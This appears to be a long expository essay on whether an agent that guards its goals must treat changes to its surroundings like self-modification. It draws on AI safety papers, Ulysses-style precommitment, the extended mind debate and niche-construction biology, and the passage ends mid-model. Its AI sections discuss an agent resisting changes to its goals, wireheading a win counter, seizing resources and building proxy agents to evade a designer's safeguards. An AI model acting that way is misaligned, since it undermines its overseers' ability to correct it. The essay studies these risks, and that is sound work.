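# Does an Agent That Wants to Keep Its Goals Have to Treat Changes to Its Surroundings Like Changes to Itself?

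## The question and the ideas it needs

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes and what it is trying to achieve. Suppose an agent's task is to win at chess. It runs on a computer in a machine room that also holds a file of instructions, which it reads at startup, and an archive of past games, from which it learns. The agent can edit its own code. It can also change the room by replacing the cooling fans, copying the instructions to a new disk, deleting old games to save space, or installing a second program to prepare its openings. Which of these acts could change what it will later want?

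Editing its own code is the most obvious way an agent might change its goals. *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture by Omohundro (2009) on how powerful AI systems would behave, illustrates the risk with a chess robot. An edit that makes the robot's algorithms more efficient helps it in every later game, but one that subtly alters its goals does harm for just as long, judged by its current goals. Omohundro concludes that such systems "will want to deliberate quite carefully before self-modifying", and he means changes to hardware as well as software. He gives no similar advice about changing an archive on a nearby disk, and it is not obvious whether he should have.

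Most ways of drawing the line between an agent and its surroundings put the archive outside the agent. Yet if an agent learns from its archive and deletes every game that ended in a draw, it may end up playing differently and perhaps aiming at something different. Does an agent that wants to keep its goals have to treat changes to its surroundings like changes to itself? Few writers ask this explicitly. The ideas needed to answer it come from the philosophy of self-control, evolutionary biology, the mathematics of self-modifying agents and experiments on learning systems, and researchers in each field drew the line between agent and surroundings for their own purposes.

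### Policies, utility functions and goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) has the most exact vocabulary. In its set-up, the agent acts, the environment sends back an observation, and the cycle repeats. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far. A policy is the rule that fixes which action the agent takes after any history. A utility function scores outcomes or histories by how well they meet the agent's goals. The paper gives each step a score *u* between 0 and 1 and adds the scores up as *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …, where γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A simple utility function for the chess agent would give 1 at each step where it wins a game and 0 at all the others.

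Such an agent "wants" to win only in the sense that it picks its actions to score well on a function of this kind. The word implies nothing about feelings. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects to the word "drive" on these grounds, pointing out that people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

Tax returns also illustrate the difference between terminal goals, which an agent has for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it has only as means to other goals. (Bostrom calls terminal goals "final.") Winning at chess is the chess agent's terminal goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes instrumental goals that could grow out of it, such as getting more computing power and money for chess books and tutors, which a chess robot could pursue by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

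An agent has goal stability if its terminal goals persist over time and continue to guide its behaviour. Bostrom argues that most agents have reason to seek this. An agent is more likely to act for its present goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The standard example, which appears in *Reflective degree of freedom*, is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he can see that he would kill people if he took it, and he currently rates that outcome low.

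This reason is instrumental, and other reasons can outweigh it. Bostrom describes an agent that adopts keeping promises as a final goal, and lets others verify that it has, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. He also describes one that deletes part of its utility function because the resources needed to store that part are likely to be worth more than the part itself. Omohundro adds an agent that acquires a taste for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, to deter attackers. Changing goals can be worthwhile for such agents. The question about surroundings concerns agents for which it is not, or at least those that would rather not change their goals by accident.

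### Where the agent stops

Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own future policy or utility function. In the chess example that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent submits its moves as text, and a bug in the interface also lets through a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. After that command every position is as good as a win. (They prove that an agent which foresees this, and judges it by its present utility function, will not send the command.)

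The definition depends on what an action does to the agent, wherever the action takes place. Besides the rewriting of source code, Everitt and colleagues give two examples: a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its program, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Driving into a rock is plainly an action on the outside world, but it counts as self-modification because it changes the rover's policy. By the same reasoning, refitting the machine room is a self-modification if and only if it changes the chess agent's policy or utility function.

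Even with that definition, an agent may not recognise which changes to its surroundings are also changes to itself. In the formal model, every action has two parts: a "world action", such as a chess move, and a choice of the policy or utility function to use at the next step. The agent knows what it has chosen in the second part. When it refits a real room, no separate part of the action specifies how the refit will change the agent. A chess agent that throws out half its archive, for example, may think it is only tidying a shelf. At the end of their paper, Everitt and colleagues list the agent's knowledge of how its actions will modify it as an assumption that later work should relax. They also leave aside the case in which someone else changes the agent's utility function.

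This problem arises for embedded agents, which are physically part of the world they act on and can be altered by it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game can reach his brain, so he never has to wonder whether he will change. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. She can therefore improve herself, but she also has to ask whether she might alter her original goals in ways she would not want. Much of the standard theory of rational choice describes agents like Alexei. The chess agent is like Alexei as long as it only plays chess, but becomes like Emmy once it can reach the machine room.

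Biologists study a similar loop called niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings and so may change the selection acting on themselves or others. A beaver's dam makes a lake that can outlast the beavers and affects which traits benefit their descendants and the other species living there. Biologists call the altered surroundings that one generation leaves to the next an ecological inheritance. They agree that this happens but dispute whether it is a cause of evolution in its own right. Selection works on populations over generations, whereas the chess agent could change its own goals by next week, so the likeness is loose until someone shows which parts of it apply to the agent.

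An update channel is any route by which the state of the surroundings alters an agent's policy or utility function. For the chess agent, the instruction file and the archive are likely update channels. The fans seem unlikely to be one unless the computer overheats.

### Four things that "its goals changed" can mean

Suppose that after the chess agent's refit, an observer says its goals have changed. In the plainest sense, this means the agent has a new utility function. The reset command makes this kind of change. Outcomes that used to score 0 now score 1, and the old goal is no longer stored anywhere in the machine.

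A real machine, though, may contain no line of code labelled "utility function". Omohundro points out that designers may leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, and that even an explicit utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world. The machine then has a stand-in for its goals, such as an instruction file or a set of numbers adjusted by training. A copying error on the new disk can alter the stand-in without anyone having edited a goal. If the agent's utility function amounts to "follow the instructions in the file", a new file changes everything the agent will try to bring about but leaves that function exactly as it was, so someone who looks only at the function will see no change.

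The agent may also have a new policy and the same utility function. If the fans fail, the processor slows down and the agent stops its search after a few moves. It then chooses differently after the same history, though it still wants to win. This matters because goal stability includes how far goals control behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the standard model without self-modification, any policy is the best policy for some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest utility to doing whatever that policy does. An observer therefore can't tell from the moves alone whether an agent that plays bad chess has lost its ability or now prefers bad chess.

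Everitt and colleagues do not count Q-learning as a change of policy, even though a program that uses this standard method keeps revising its estimates of how good each move is. The program follows a single rule from whole histories to actions, and learning only gives that rule more history to work with. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) similarly treats an agent's memory as part of what it observes. On that convention, pruning an archive that serves as the agent's memory gives the same policy a new observation and does not change the agent. The convention is sound, but the pruning can still affect how the agent will act next year, so an agent that cares about its future actions still has reason to be concerned.

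Lastly, the agent may have new instrumental goals under the same terminal ones. For example, once it has the faster disk it wanted, it may want something else. Bostrom exempts such changes from his argument about keeping goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns, and a chess agent that froze them would play worse. The exemption is less safe when the agent hands a subgoal over to something else. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. The sub-agent may propose plans that look profitable but would destroy the world. A program that the chess agent installs to prepare openings, and that has no other goal, poses a small version of the same risk, because its terminal goal is something the agent wanted only as a means.

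One familiar failure belongs under none of these headings. Omohundro's chess robot has a register that counts its wins. If its designers told it to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number directly instead of playing chess. Its play collapses, but its goal has not changed, because its designers specified the wrong goal from the start. Everitt and colleagues also separate this problem from goal change. Their proof covers an agent's changes to its utility function, and they warn that it does not cover an agent that rigs the chessboard program to give it rewards for games it has not won.

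### Reflective stability

Reflective stability is the usual technical name for an agent's tendency to stay as it is in some respect. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* considers an agent that can choose how to modify its own code or construct a successor. The agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it will construct only a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips is reflectively stable in that want, because a successor that wanted other things would make fewer paperclips.

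Reflective consistency is weaker, requiring only that the agent can approve of a successor like itself, though it may approve of others too. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility meets a set threshold. Say that a chess satisficer accepts any plan that it expects to win at least six games in ten. It can approve of another satisficer with the same threshold, so it is reflectively consistent. But it can also approve of a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest expected utility and might win nine games in ten. The satisficer has no reason under its own rule to prefer the successor that resembles it. It may build the maximizer without making a mistake by its own standards, and that single replacement would remove the moderation that someone may have chosen it for.

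Some agents don't meet even the weaker condition. Demski and colleagues give the example of agents that follow causal decision theory, which rates an act only by its effects. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already filled two boxes based on its forecast of the agent's choice. An agent that follows causal decision theory in this problem would rather follow a different theory.

A stable utility function is not necessarily a good one. Many utility functions are stable in this sense, including the paperclip maximizer's, so reflection tends to leave an agent with the goals it started with. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, describe the designer's problem as building safeguards that an AI would not disable if it could. They add that such problems were not obviously present in the language models of the time, and that researchers disagreed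 about whether anyone would need to solve them.

Yudkowsky's definition covers both editing oneself and building a successor, which is a change to the outside world. The chess agent could leave its own code untouched and build a new player on the next rack. Any account of goal stability that ignored this would be easy to get around, as Omohundro saw. If designers give a system a revulsion against altering itself, it may build proxy agents to run the computations it will not run itself, or add a layer of software on top of its own code and change only that layer. Demski and Garrabrant go further and deny that the two acts differ in any deep way, writing that to an embedded agent, the future self "is just another part of the environment".

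If they are right, the boundary between self and surroundings already fails in one case, the building of a successor. That may not extend to the rest of the surroundings, because a successor has a policy and goals that the builder can compare with its own current ones, while fans and archives have neither. Demski and colleagues come closer to the case of the machine room in two places. First, they want assurance that an AI system has no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating the humans around it, who are part of its surroundings. Second, they set hardware details aside on the condition that the hardware runs the software faithfully. In the chess agent's case, the refit would have to meet that condition.

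### Two readings of equal treatment

Treating changes to itself and changes to its surroundings alike can mean two things, and an agent could accept one and reject the other. It could judge both by the same standard, for instance by how well its present terminal goals would fare if it made the change. Or it could be equally cautious about both, with the same presumption against each, so that it would require as much delay, inspection or proof before refitting a room as before editing its own code.

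The same test can give different answers in different cases. An agent applying it may quickly approve the new fans, delay the new instruction file for a week, and approve an edit to its own code that only speeds up a calculation. Everitt and colleagues argue against including a penalty for all self-modification in the utility function, partly because some edits, like that last one, save computing time and leave behaviour almost unchanged, and partly because a rule that allowed only those edits might be hard to write.

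The same caution can take a lot of work. The Gödel machine, one design they discuss, rewrites its code only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. An agent that applied this rule to its surroundings would have to prove the same thing about changing a fan before it could do so. One could defend this caution on the grounds that the agent often cannot tell in advance which changes are harmless, and that an agent whose goal has been altered is unlikely to see the new goal as an error.

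An agent that applies the same test to every change may still put most of its effort into scrutinizing its code, if edits to code are more likely to affect its goals or are harder to undo. It could also find that the archive needs more scrutiny than the code. When the agent can forecast a change's effect, it judges the change by that forecast. Otherwise it needs a default level of suspicion, which should depend on how many update channels run through the room and how well the agent knows them.

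## From 1979: people who keep their goals by changing their surroundings

People often rearrange their surroundings to keep a goal. The standard example comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to sail home but also to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, tells them to ignore whatever he orders while the song lasts, and stops their ears with wax. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used this story as the model for a family of actions. Elster's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2009), which opens a later book on the subject, describes the 1979 essay as a discussion of "precommitment or self-binding", with examples from animals as well as people.

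### The rope and the wax

Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to change what he wants. He has himself tied to the mast so that the change will do no damage, rather than trying to change his own mind. Why does he need a rope, and not just a firm resolution?

The philosopher Bruno Verbeek traces Elster's answer to a definition. For Elster, an agent prefers one thing to another if and only if she chooses it when offered both. On that definition, nobody can choose against her own preference. If Ulysses comes to prefer the Sirens while he is free to go to them, he will go, so he has to act beforehand to prevent it. In Elster's account, a person commits herself when she does something now that removes some of her later options. Readers who think people can act against their preferences will find the definition too strict, but they should still agree that Ulysses has reason to be tied up if his resolve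 might fail.

Everyday temptation has a similar structure. Psychologists and economists often describe it with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size *A* that is *D* days away has a present value of *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* = 1 and a woman can spend her savings either on clothes in 10 days, which will be worth 500 to her then, or on a party in 13 days, which will be worth 1,000. Today the clothes have a present value of 500/11, or about 45, and the party 1,000/14, or about 71, so she plans on the party. On day 10 the clothes have a value of 500 and the party only 1,000/4, or 250, so she buys the clothes, even though she has learned nothing new about either option. If she discounted by the same fraction for each day of delay, both values would rise in the same proportion as the days passed, and she would not switch.

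With these numbers, her preference switches from the party to the clothes on day 8. Before then, she is willing to lock the money away for the party. When she later prefers the clothes, she can't pay for them, and she has her party on day 13. Heath and Anderson, in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, use the same model for people who put off washing the dishes until the dirt has hardened. They use it to describe the pattern and take no position on why people discount this way.

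While the song lasts, Ulysses wants to go to the Sirens. The rope doesn't prevent this change in preference, but it preserves his original goal's hold on his behaviour by restraining him until the song is over and he wants to go home again. The wax closes an update channel, since the crew never hear the song and so never come to want what it offers.

Neither device settles whether the earlier goal deserves protection. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking his graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Heath and Anderson mention a study of pregnant women who had decided before labour to do without pain control. Most reversed the decision once active labour began, and almost all of those returned to their original view within three months of the birth. One could say that labour distorted their preferences, but Heath and Anderson think one could just as easily side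 with the woman in pain and suspect that the standing preference involves some self-deception. An agent that judges every change by its present goals can answer Pelc's question, but only by always trusting the self that is doing the judging, so it would protect a rash goal as firmly as a wise one.

### A savings account and a lesson for students

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) reports a field experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines. The researchers and the bank designed a savings account from which clients could not withdraw money until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was all that clients gained by choosing it.

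The researchers randomly assigned half of 4,001 clients to receive the offer and a quarter to receive a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts. The remaining quarter, the control group, heard nothing from the bank. The analysis covers the 1,777 people who completed a household survey. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28.4 percent) opened an account. After twelve months, average balances in the group assigned to the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about eight US dollars) relative to the control group, or about 81 percent of the balance before the experiment. The average includes clients who turned the account down, so the effect on those who opened one was presumably larger.

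The survey had also asked people to make hypothetical choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Women who were more impatient about the near future than about the distant future were significantly more likely to open the account, as one would expect if they foresaw that their preferences would reverse. The pattern for men was similar but not statistically significant. Some people may have refused the account because they didn't foresee their own reversals and so saw no reason to accept a restriction, though many clients may not have had this problem.

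The account was not purely an external constraint, however. Clients wrote down what they were saving for, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the money may have raised savings by itself. Most account holders also bought a locked collecting box, and only the bank had a key. The box was easy to break open, so it worked mainly as a psychological barrier.

The psychologist Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2016) tested a strategy closer to the wax. They gave high school and college students a 15-minute lesson on "situation modification", or changing one's surroundings to make temptation weaker, and asked them to apply it however they liked. They encouraged a comparison group to use willpower. According to Character Lab's *Situation Modification*, a short account by Duckworth, the students who had learned to change their surroundings were better able to meet their academic goals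 over the following week. In theory, a student who leaves her phone in another room may never feel an urge she has to suppress.

A week is a short time, and later research has not consistently found that changing the situation works better than other methods. *Working from home during the COVID-19 crisis* cites Duckworth's experiments, which favour changing the situation, and other studies in which strategies used early and late in a temptation worked about equally well. *Self-control strategies to reduce meat consumption* also calls the evidence mixed. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Willpower Doesn't Work. This Does*, Duckworth describes a survey of thousands of teenagers in which those who kept their phones farther away while studying earned higher grades. Conscientious students may both keep their phones away and earn higher grades, so the survey can't show that the distance caused the grades.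 Duckworth adds that adults ate better when experimenters encouraged them to keep unhealthy food at a distance.

These results make it reasonable to believe that people can protect a plan by changing their surroundings, though not that this is always the best way. The studies concern temporary reversals, in which clients and students were at risk of neglecting goals they would probably have endorsed again a week later. They are much weaker evidence about whether surroundings can prevent a lasting change in what someone wants for its own sake.

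### Otto's notebook

So far the surroundings have acted on a mind that stays inside the head. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the mind can extend beyond it. Their main premise, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that part of the world is part of our thinking when it does a job we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head. Chalmers recalls in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* that the principle was already in a short article Clark handed him in March 1995.

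Clark and Chalmers give the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers think that if a neural implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and they see no reason except location to treat the button differently.

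The more famous example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Before Inga recalled the address, she already believed the museum was on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what the memory does for her.

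They don't extend this to everything a person might look up. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically trusts what he finds there. Each entry is also there because he consciously endorsed it at some point, though they are unsure whether a belief requires this. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not qualify. Being separated from the notebook occasionally doesn't matter much, since Inga also loses access to her memories when she is asleep or drunk.

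The uncertainty about past endorsement matters if someone tampers with the notebook. Suppose a stranger changes the address. If belief does not require past endorsement, Otto now believes the new address, and the stranger has changed Otto's mind by editing the notebook. If it does, Otto does not believe the new address, but he will still walk to the wrong street. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of tampering without settling it, but anyone who cares where Otto ends up should guard the notebook either way.

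Their argument is mainly about beliefs. They mention desires only in an aside about a waiter who keeps track of a regular customer's favourite meals. The claim that an agent's goals can be partly in its surroundings therefore goes further than their argument, though in a direction they would probably accept. They do conclude that the self extends beyond the skin, and that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person.

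### Part of the mind, or a support for it?

The main objection is that a causal connection, however close, does not make one thing part of another. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa make this objection in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). The rope controls what Ulysses does more tightly than his wishes do while the song lasts, yet nobody would call it part of his mind.

Clark replies, in the same collection, that a notebook connected to a person can be part of a system that thinks without thinking itself, just as a single neuron can. Whether it is part of the system depends on its role there. This answers the charge of a simple fallacy and explains why the rope is excluded, since Ulysses doesn't consult it or store anything in it. But it leaves a dispute about how similar the notebook's role has to be to that of memory. Human memory reworks its contents over time, for instance, while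 ink on a page stays the same. Clark and Chalmers regard such differences as shallow, but an opponent can reasonably regard them as essential to memory.

Wheeler is inclined to think the extended mind view is defensible, but he puts the burden of proof on its supporters because a more modest rival is available. On that view, thinking depends heavily on its surroundings but still happens inside the person.

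The philosopher Kim Sterelny proposed in 2010 to treat aids like the notebook as scaffolding, meaning outside support that people build for their own abilities. He compares them with cooking, which has spared the human gut a good deal of work, though there is little to gain from counting the soup pot as part of the digestive system. In his view, the extended mind describes an extreme case of scaffolding, in which one person relies on a single resource that is highly dependable and closely fitted to them. Most resources are less personal, and many of the most important ones are shared and inherited from earlier generations. He prefers to describe them as a kind of niche construction.

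Sterelny's approach is more practical for an agent that wants to keep its goals, because it replaces a yes-or-no question about what belongs to the mind with questions of degree, such as how much the agent relies on a resource and how many others can alter it. A shared library may be less a part of anyone's mind than Otto's notebook is of his, but more people can change it.

### The extended will

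Heath and Anderson carry the argument from thinking over to self-control. People tend to picture someone with great self-control as having exceptional willpower. Heath and Anderson suspect that such a person has more often arranged life so as to need very little of it. They describe running shoes placed in front of the coffee maker, which prompt the run before the newspaper can get in the way, and a desk built into the entrance of a house so that its owner could answer letters as soon as she opened them. Deleting bookmarks to distracting websites works the other way, by making a bad habit slightly harder to start. Other people help too, by setting deadlines, nagging, or simply being good company, since working among diligent people tends to make a person diligent. (Heath and Anderson add that the company of slackers has the opposite effect.)

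College students, especially in their first two years, procrastinate much more than the general public, but their procrastination in college poorly predicts their work habits elsewhere. If weak character were mainly to blame, one would expect them to procrastinate elsewhere too. Heath and Anderson argue that students procrastinate because they have lost the supports they had at home, including parental supervision and a regular place to study. The evidence fits that account but doesn't prove it, since college also brings new freedom and a different kind of work.

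Many supports of this kind come from someone other than the person who relies on them. Television stations once stopped broadcasting around midnight and British pubs closed early, which made it easier for people to go to bed on time, whether or not anyone had planned it. Heath and Anderson point out that such arrangements are much easier to dismantle than to create. Duckworth, Laibson and Milkman, in *Beyond Willpower*, distinguish measures that people take for themselves, such as deleting a video game, from those that others take on their behalf, such as enrolling employees automatically in a savings plan, sometimes without their awareness or consent. Whoever controls these supports has some control over which of their preferences people act on.

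An external aid can also change the person who uses it. Heath and Anderson describe older Chinese merchants who trained on the abacus, a counting frame with sliding beads, and can now calculate without one, though their fingers still move slightly as they do it. Taking the abacus away would no longer undo the change.

An agent that wanted to keep its goals would therefore be unwise to adopt a default rule against changing its surroundings. That rule would have counted against the rope, the savings account and the phone in the other room. It also would not have helped the drinkers whose pubs began to stay open later, because the drinkers had not made that change themselves.

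The parity principle suggests a better rule: judge a thing by what it does for the agent, not by where it is. Otto has as much reason to protect his notebook as Inga has to protect her memory, and much less reason to protect a guidebook he will use once. Sterelny could accept this advice while denying that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because losing it would disrupt Otto's plans either way. The principle therefore supports applying the same test to changes inside and outside the agent, but not the same caution towards everything outside. To apply the test, an agent has to know which parts of its surroundings help keep its goals stable, which many first-year students learn only after leaving home.

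## 1983 to 2003: how biologists came to model organisms that change their own selection

Ulysses and Otto changed their surroundings on purpose, and each knew roughly what the rope or the notebook would do for him. A beaver has no plans for its descendants, but its dam helps determine which of them survive. Between 1983 and 2003, a few biologists named this process, wrote equations for it and argued that evolutionary theory had neglected it. Their models show what can happen to a population whose members change their surroundings without foreseeing the consequences.

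### Locks and keys

In the usual picture of adaptation, the environment poses problems and organisms evolve solutions, such as fins for moving through water and wings for moving through air. Organisms vary, and those with better solutions leave more offspring. The biologist George Williams wrote in 1992 that "organisms adapt to their environments, never vice versa" (quoted in Aaby and Ramsey, *Three Kinds of Niche Construction*).

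The geneticist Richard Lewontin had attacked this picture nine years earlier. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983) likens it to filing a key to fit a lock, where the lock is the niche and has to exist before the key. But ecologists describe a bird's niche by listing what the bird eats, where it nests and how it courts, and nobody could write that list before the bird existed. No animal crawls on its belly, lays eggs and eats grass, although snakes live in grass. If there is an unfilled niche for such an animal, there are countless others, and the picture offers no way to tell which of them species will evolve to fill.

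Some marsupials in Australia evolved to closely resemble wolves, moles and rats. Defenders of the view that niches exist before the species that fill them can cite these resemblances as evidence. Levins and Lewontin answer that no marsupial whales or bats evolved, so species do not always fill the supposed niches. They admit that the resemblances still need some other explanation.

Their second complaint is that organisms partly make their own environments, in two senses. First, an organism's way of life determines which parts of the world matter to it. The stones under a tree belong to the environment of a thrush, which breaks snail shells on them, but not to that of a woodpecker, which has no use for them. Second, organisms physically change their surroundings. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow, and hardwoods replace them. One can doubt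 that the woodpecker "makes" anything and still accept the point about the pines. Later biologists mostly modeled physical changes like those the pines cause.

### Two pairs of equations

Lewontin expressed the disagreement in two pairs of equations, which Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003) reproduce in *Niche Construction*. The first pair represents the usual picture:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

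d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

*O* is the state of the organisms, *E* is the state of their environment and *t* is time. The left-hand sides are the rates at which *O* and *E* change, and *f* and *g* are the rules that determine those rates. How the organisms evolve depends on their current state and on their environment. The environment can change too, as it does when an ice age begins, but the organisms have no effect on it. One could therefore work out the environment's whole history first, and then work out how the organisms responded.

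Lewontin's second pair adds one letter:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*)

Now the environment's rate of change depends on the organisms as well, and nobody can work out either history without the other.

These equations make no predictions until *f* and *g* are specified. In *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021) call them a heuristic and turn them into a working model. In one of their examples, *P* is the type of a virus or other pathogen, and *E* is the type that its hosts' immune systems remember. The pathogen's fitness, or reproductive success, is *w*(1 − e^(−(*P* − *E*)²/σ²)), where *w* is the fitness of a type the hosts have never met and σ measures how far immunity to one type protects against similar ones. When *P* equals *E*, the hosts recognise the pathogen perfectly and its fitness is zero. When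 *P* and *E* differ by σ, its fitness is about 63 percent of *w*. Selection drives *P* away from *E*, but the hosts then learn to recognise the new type, so *E* follows. The pathogen keeps adapting but never reaches its best state, because its own spread keeps changing which type the hosts recognise. In Lewontin's first pair of equations, the hosts' memory could not respond to the pathogen.

### Ecological inheritance

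The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee introduced the term "niche construction" in 1988. In *An introduction to niche construction theory*, Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) also credit him with the idea of ecological inheritance and with first arguing that niche construction is an evolutionary process. Lewontin's readers had mostly taken his examples as part of his criticism of other biologists' explanations, but Odling-Smee wanted a theory of the examples.

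A change to the surroundings has to last, or keep recurring, to affect evolution. Wind, rain and other animals undo much of what organisms do. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996), in an article also called *Niche Construction*, use three animals to show how a change can have a lasting effect anyway. A spider's web may not survive the day, but spiders inherit genes for web-building, so nearly every spider in every generation lives with a web. That has been enough to favour further traits, such as building dummy spiders that draw birds' attention. A cuckoo chick, unlike a spider, inherits something outside its body, the nest of another species in which its mother laid the egg. An earthworm lives in soil that many generations of earthworms have burrowed through, mixed and fertilised.

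The cuckoo's nest and the worm's soil are ecological inheritances, which are harder to trace than genes. Unlike genes, soil can be inherited without being copied, as long as it persists. An animal receives its genes once, from its parents, but any neighbour, including its own offspring and members of other species, can alter its surroundings at any time. Odling-Smee and colleagues compare ecological inheritance to the inheritance of property.

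The earthworm also shows that altered surroundings can prevent change. Its ancestors lived in water, and an animal that moves onto land would normally need new ways to conserve moisture. By tunnelling, secreting mucus and dragging leaves underground, earthworms have kept their surroundings wet enough to retain the kidneys of a freshwater animal. The effect is like that of Ulysses' rope, except that the worms did not intend it. In *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001) predict from cases like this that species good at regulating their surroundings should evolve less when the climate changes. They expect early humans, for instance, to have adapted their bodies to heat and cold less than other mammals did.

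### The dam as part of the beaver

Richard Dawkins had taken a different approach to the beaver's dam in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), arguing that the effects of genes extend beyond the body. An organism's phenotype is the set of traits it develops, such as its teeth or fur. If a gene leads beavers to build better dams, and beavers with better dams raise more young, the gene will spread, just as a gene for sharper teeth would. Dawkins therefore counted the dam as part of the phenotype of the beaver's genes. On his account, the dam matters to evolution through its effect on the success of the genes that lead beavers to build it.

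Odling-Smee and colleagues call this obviously right but too restricted. When beavers live in the lake behind a dam, the lake changes which tails, diets, social habits and defences against disease work best. Genes other than those for dam building influence these traits, and the lake affects the success of these other genes whether or not it helps the dam-building genes. According to *What's new about niche construction theory?*, this altered selection can last for decades.

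Organisms can also change their own selection without having a gene for making the change. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos learns to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine, which has probably favoured a bill that can hold tools over the long, sharp bill of a true woodpecker. Snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow just under the surface of limestone. They grind up the rock to reach them, turning roughly a tonne per hectare into soil each year. The soil is a by-product of feeding, so it is not an extended phenotype, but Laland, Matthews and Feldman point out that it supports a whole desert ecosystem and has plausibly affected evolution there.

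Dawkins was asking how far the adaptations that genes produce can extend, so this criticism does not refute him. But anyone who wants to know everything a dam will do to beavers will need to consider effects that his account leaves out.

### Two genes and a resource

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman used models of two genes to investigate whether such side effects could make much difference. Variants of the first gene determine whether their carriers build up some resource in the environment. The amount of that resource determines which variant, or allele, of the second gene does better, *A* or *a*. In earthworms, the first gene might affect how they process soil and the second how much mucus they secrete.

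In the first model, from *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996), only the population's own building affects the resource. *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1999) also lets the resource grow or shrink independently of the population. The 2001 paper on culture replaces the first gene with a habit that children learn from their parents. When children copy their parents without favouring either habit, that model gives the same results as the genetic ones in nearly every case, and this report uses its equations.

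Let *R* be the amount of the resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *x* be the proportion of the population that builds. In the simpler model, *R* is the average of *x* over the last *n* generations. In the fuller one, the amount in generation *t* is

*R*ₜ = λ₁*R*ₜ₋₁(1 − γ*x*ₜ) + λ₂*x*ₜ + λ₃

The first term is what remains of the last generation's resource. Without builders, a proportion λ₁ of it would survive, and γ measures how much of that the builders use up or destroy. The second term is what the builders add, and λ₃ is renewal from other sources, such as rain. For simplicity, builders in the model either add to the resource or deplete it, so either γ or λ₂ is always zero.

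An animal has two copies of the second gene. If nothing but the resource affects survival, the fitnesses are

*w*₁ = 1 + ε*R* for *AA*

*w*₂ = 1 + ε√(*R*(1 − *R*)) for *Aa*

*w*₃ = 1 + ε(1 − *R*) for *aa*

where ε sets how strongly the resource matters. When ε is positive, selection favours *A* if *R* is above 0.5 and *a* if it is below. Finally, if *p* is the frequency of *A* and *q* = 1 − *p* is that of *a*, the frequency of *A* in the next generation is

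*p*′ = *p*(*pw*₁ + *qw*₂)/*W*

where *W* is the population's average fitness, *p*²*w*₁ + 2*pqw*₂ + *q*²*w*₃.

Suppose that 80 percent of the resource survives each generation, that builders only add to it, and that there is no other renewal. Then λ₁ = 0.8, λ₂ = 0.2, and γ and λ₃ are zero. Let ε be 0.3, a value the 2001 paper uses. At first nobody builds, there is no resource, and half the copies of the second gene are *A*. Then everybody builds for ten generations, after which everybody stops. (A real habit or gene would spread gradually, but the abrupt change makes the effect easier to see.)

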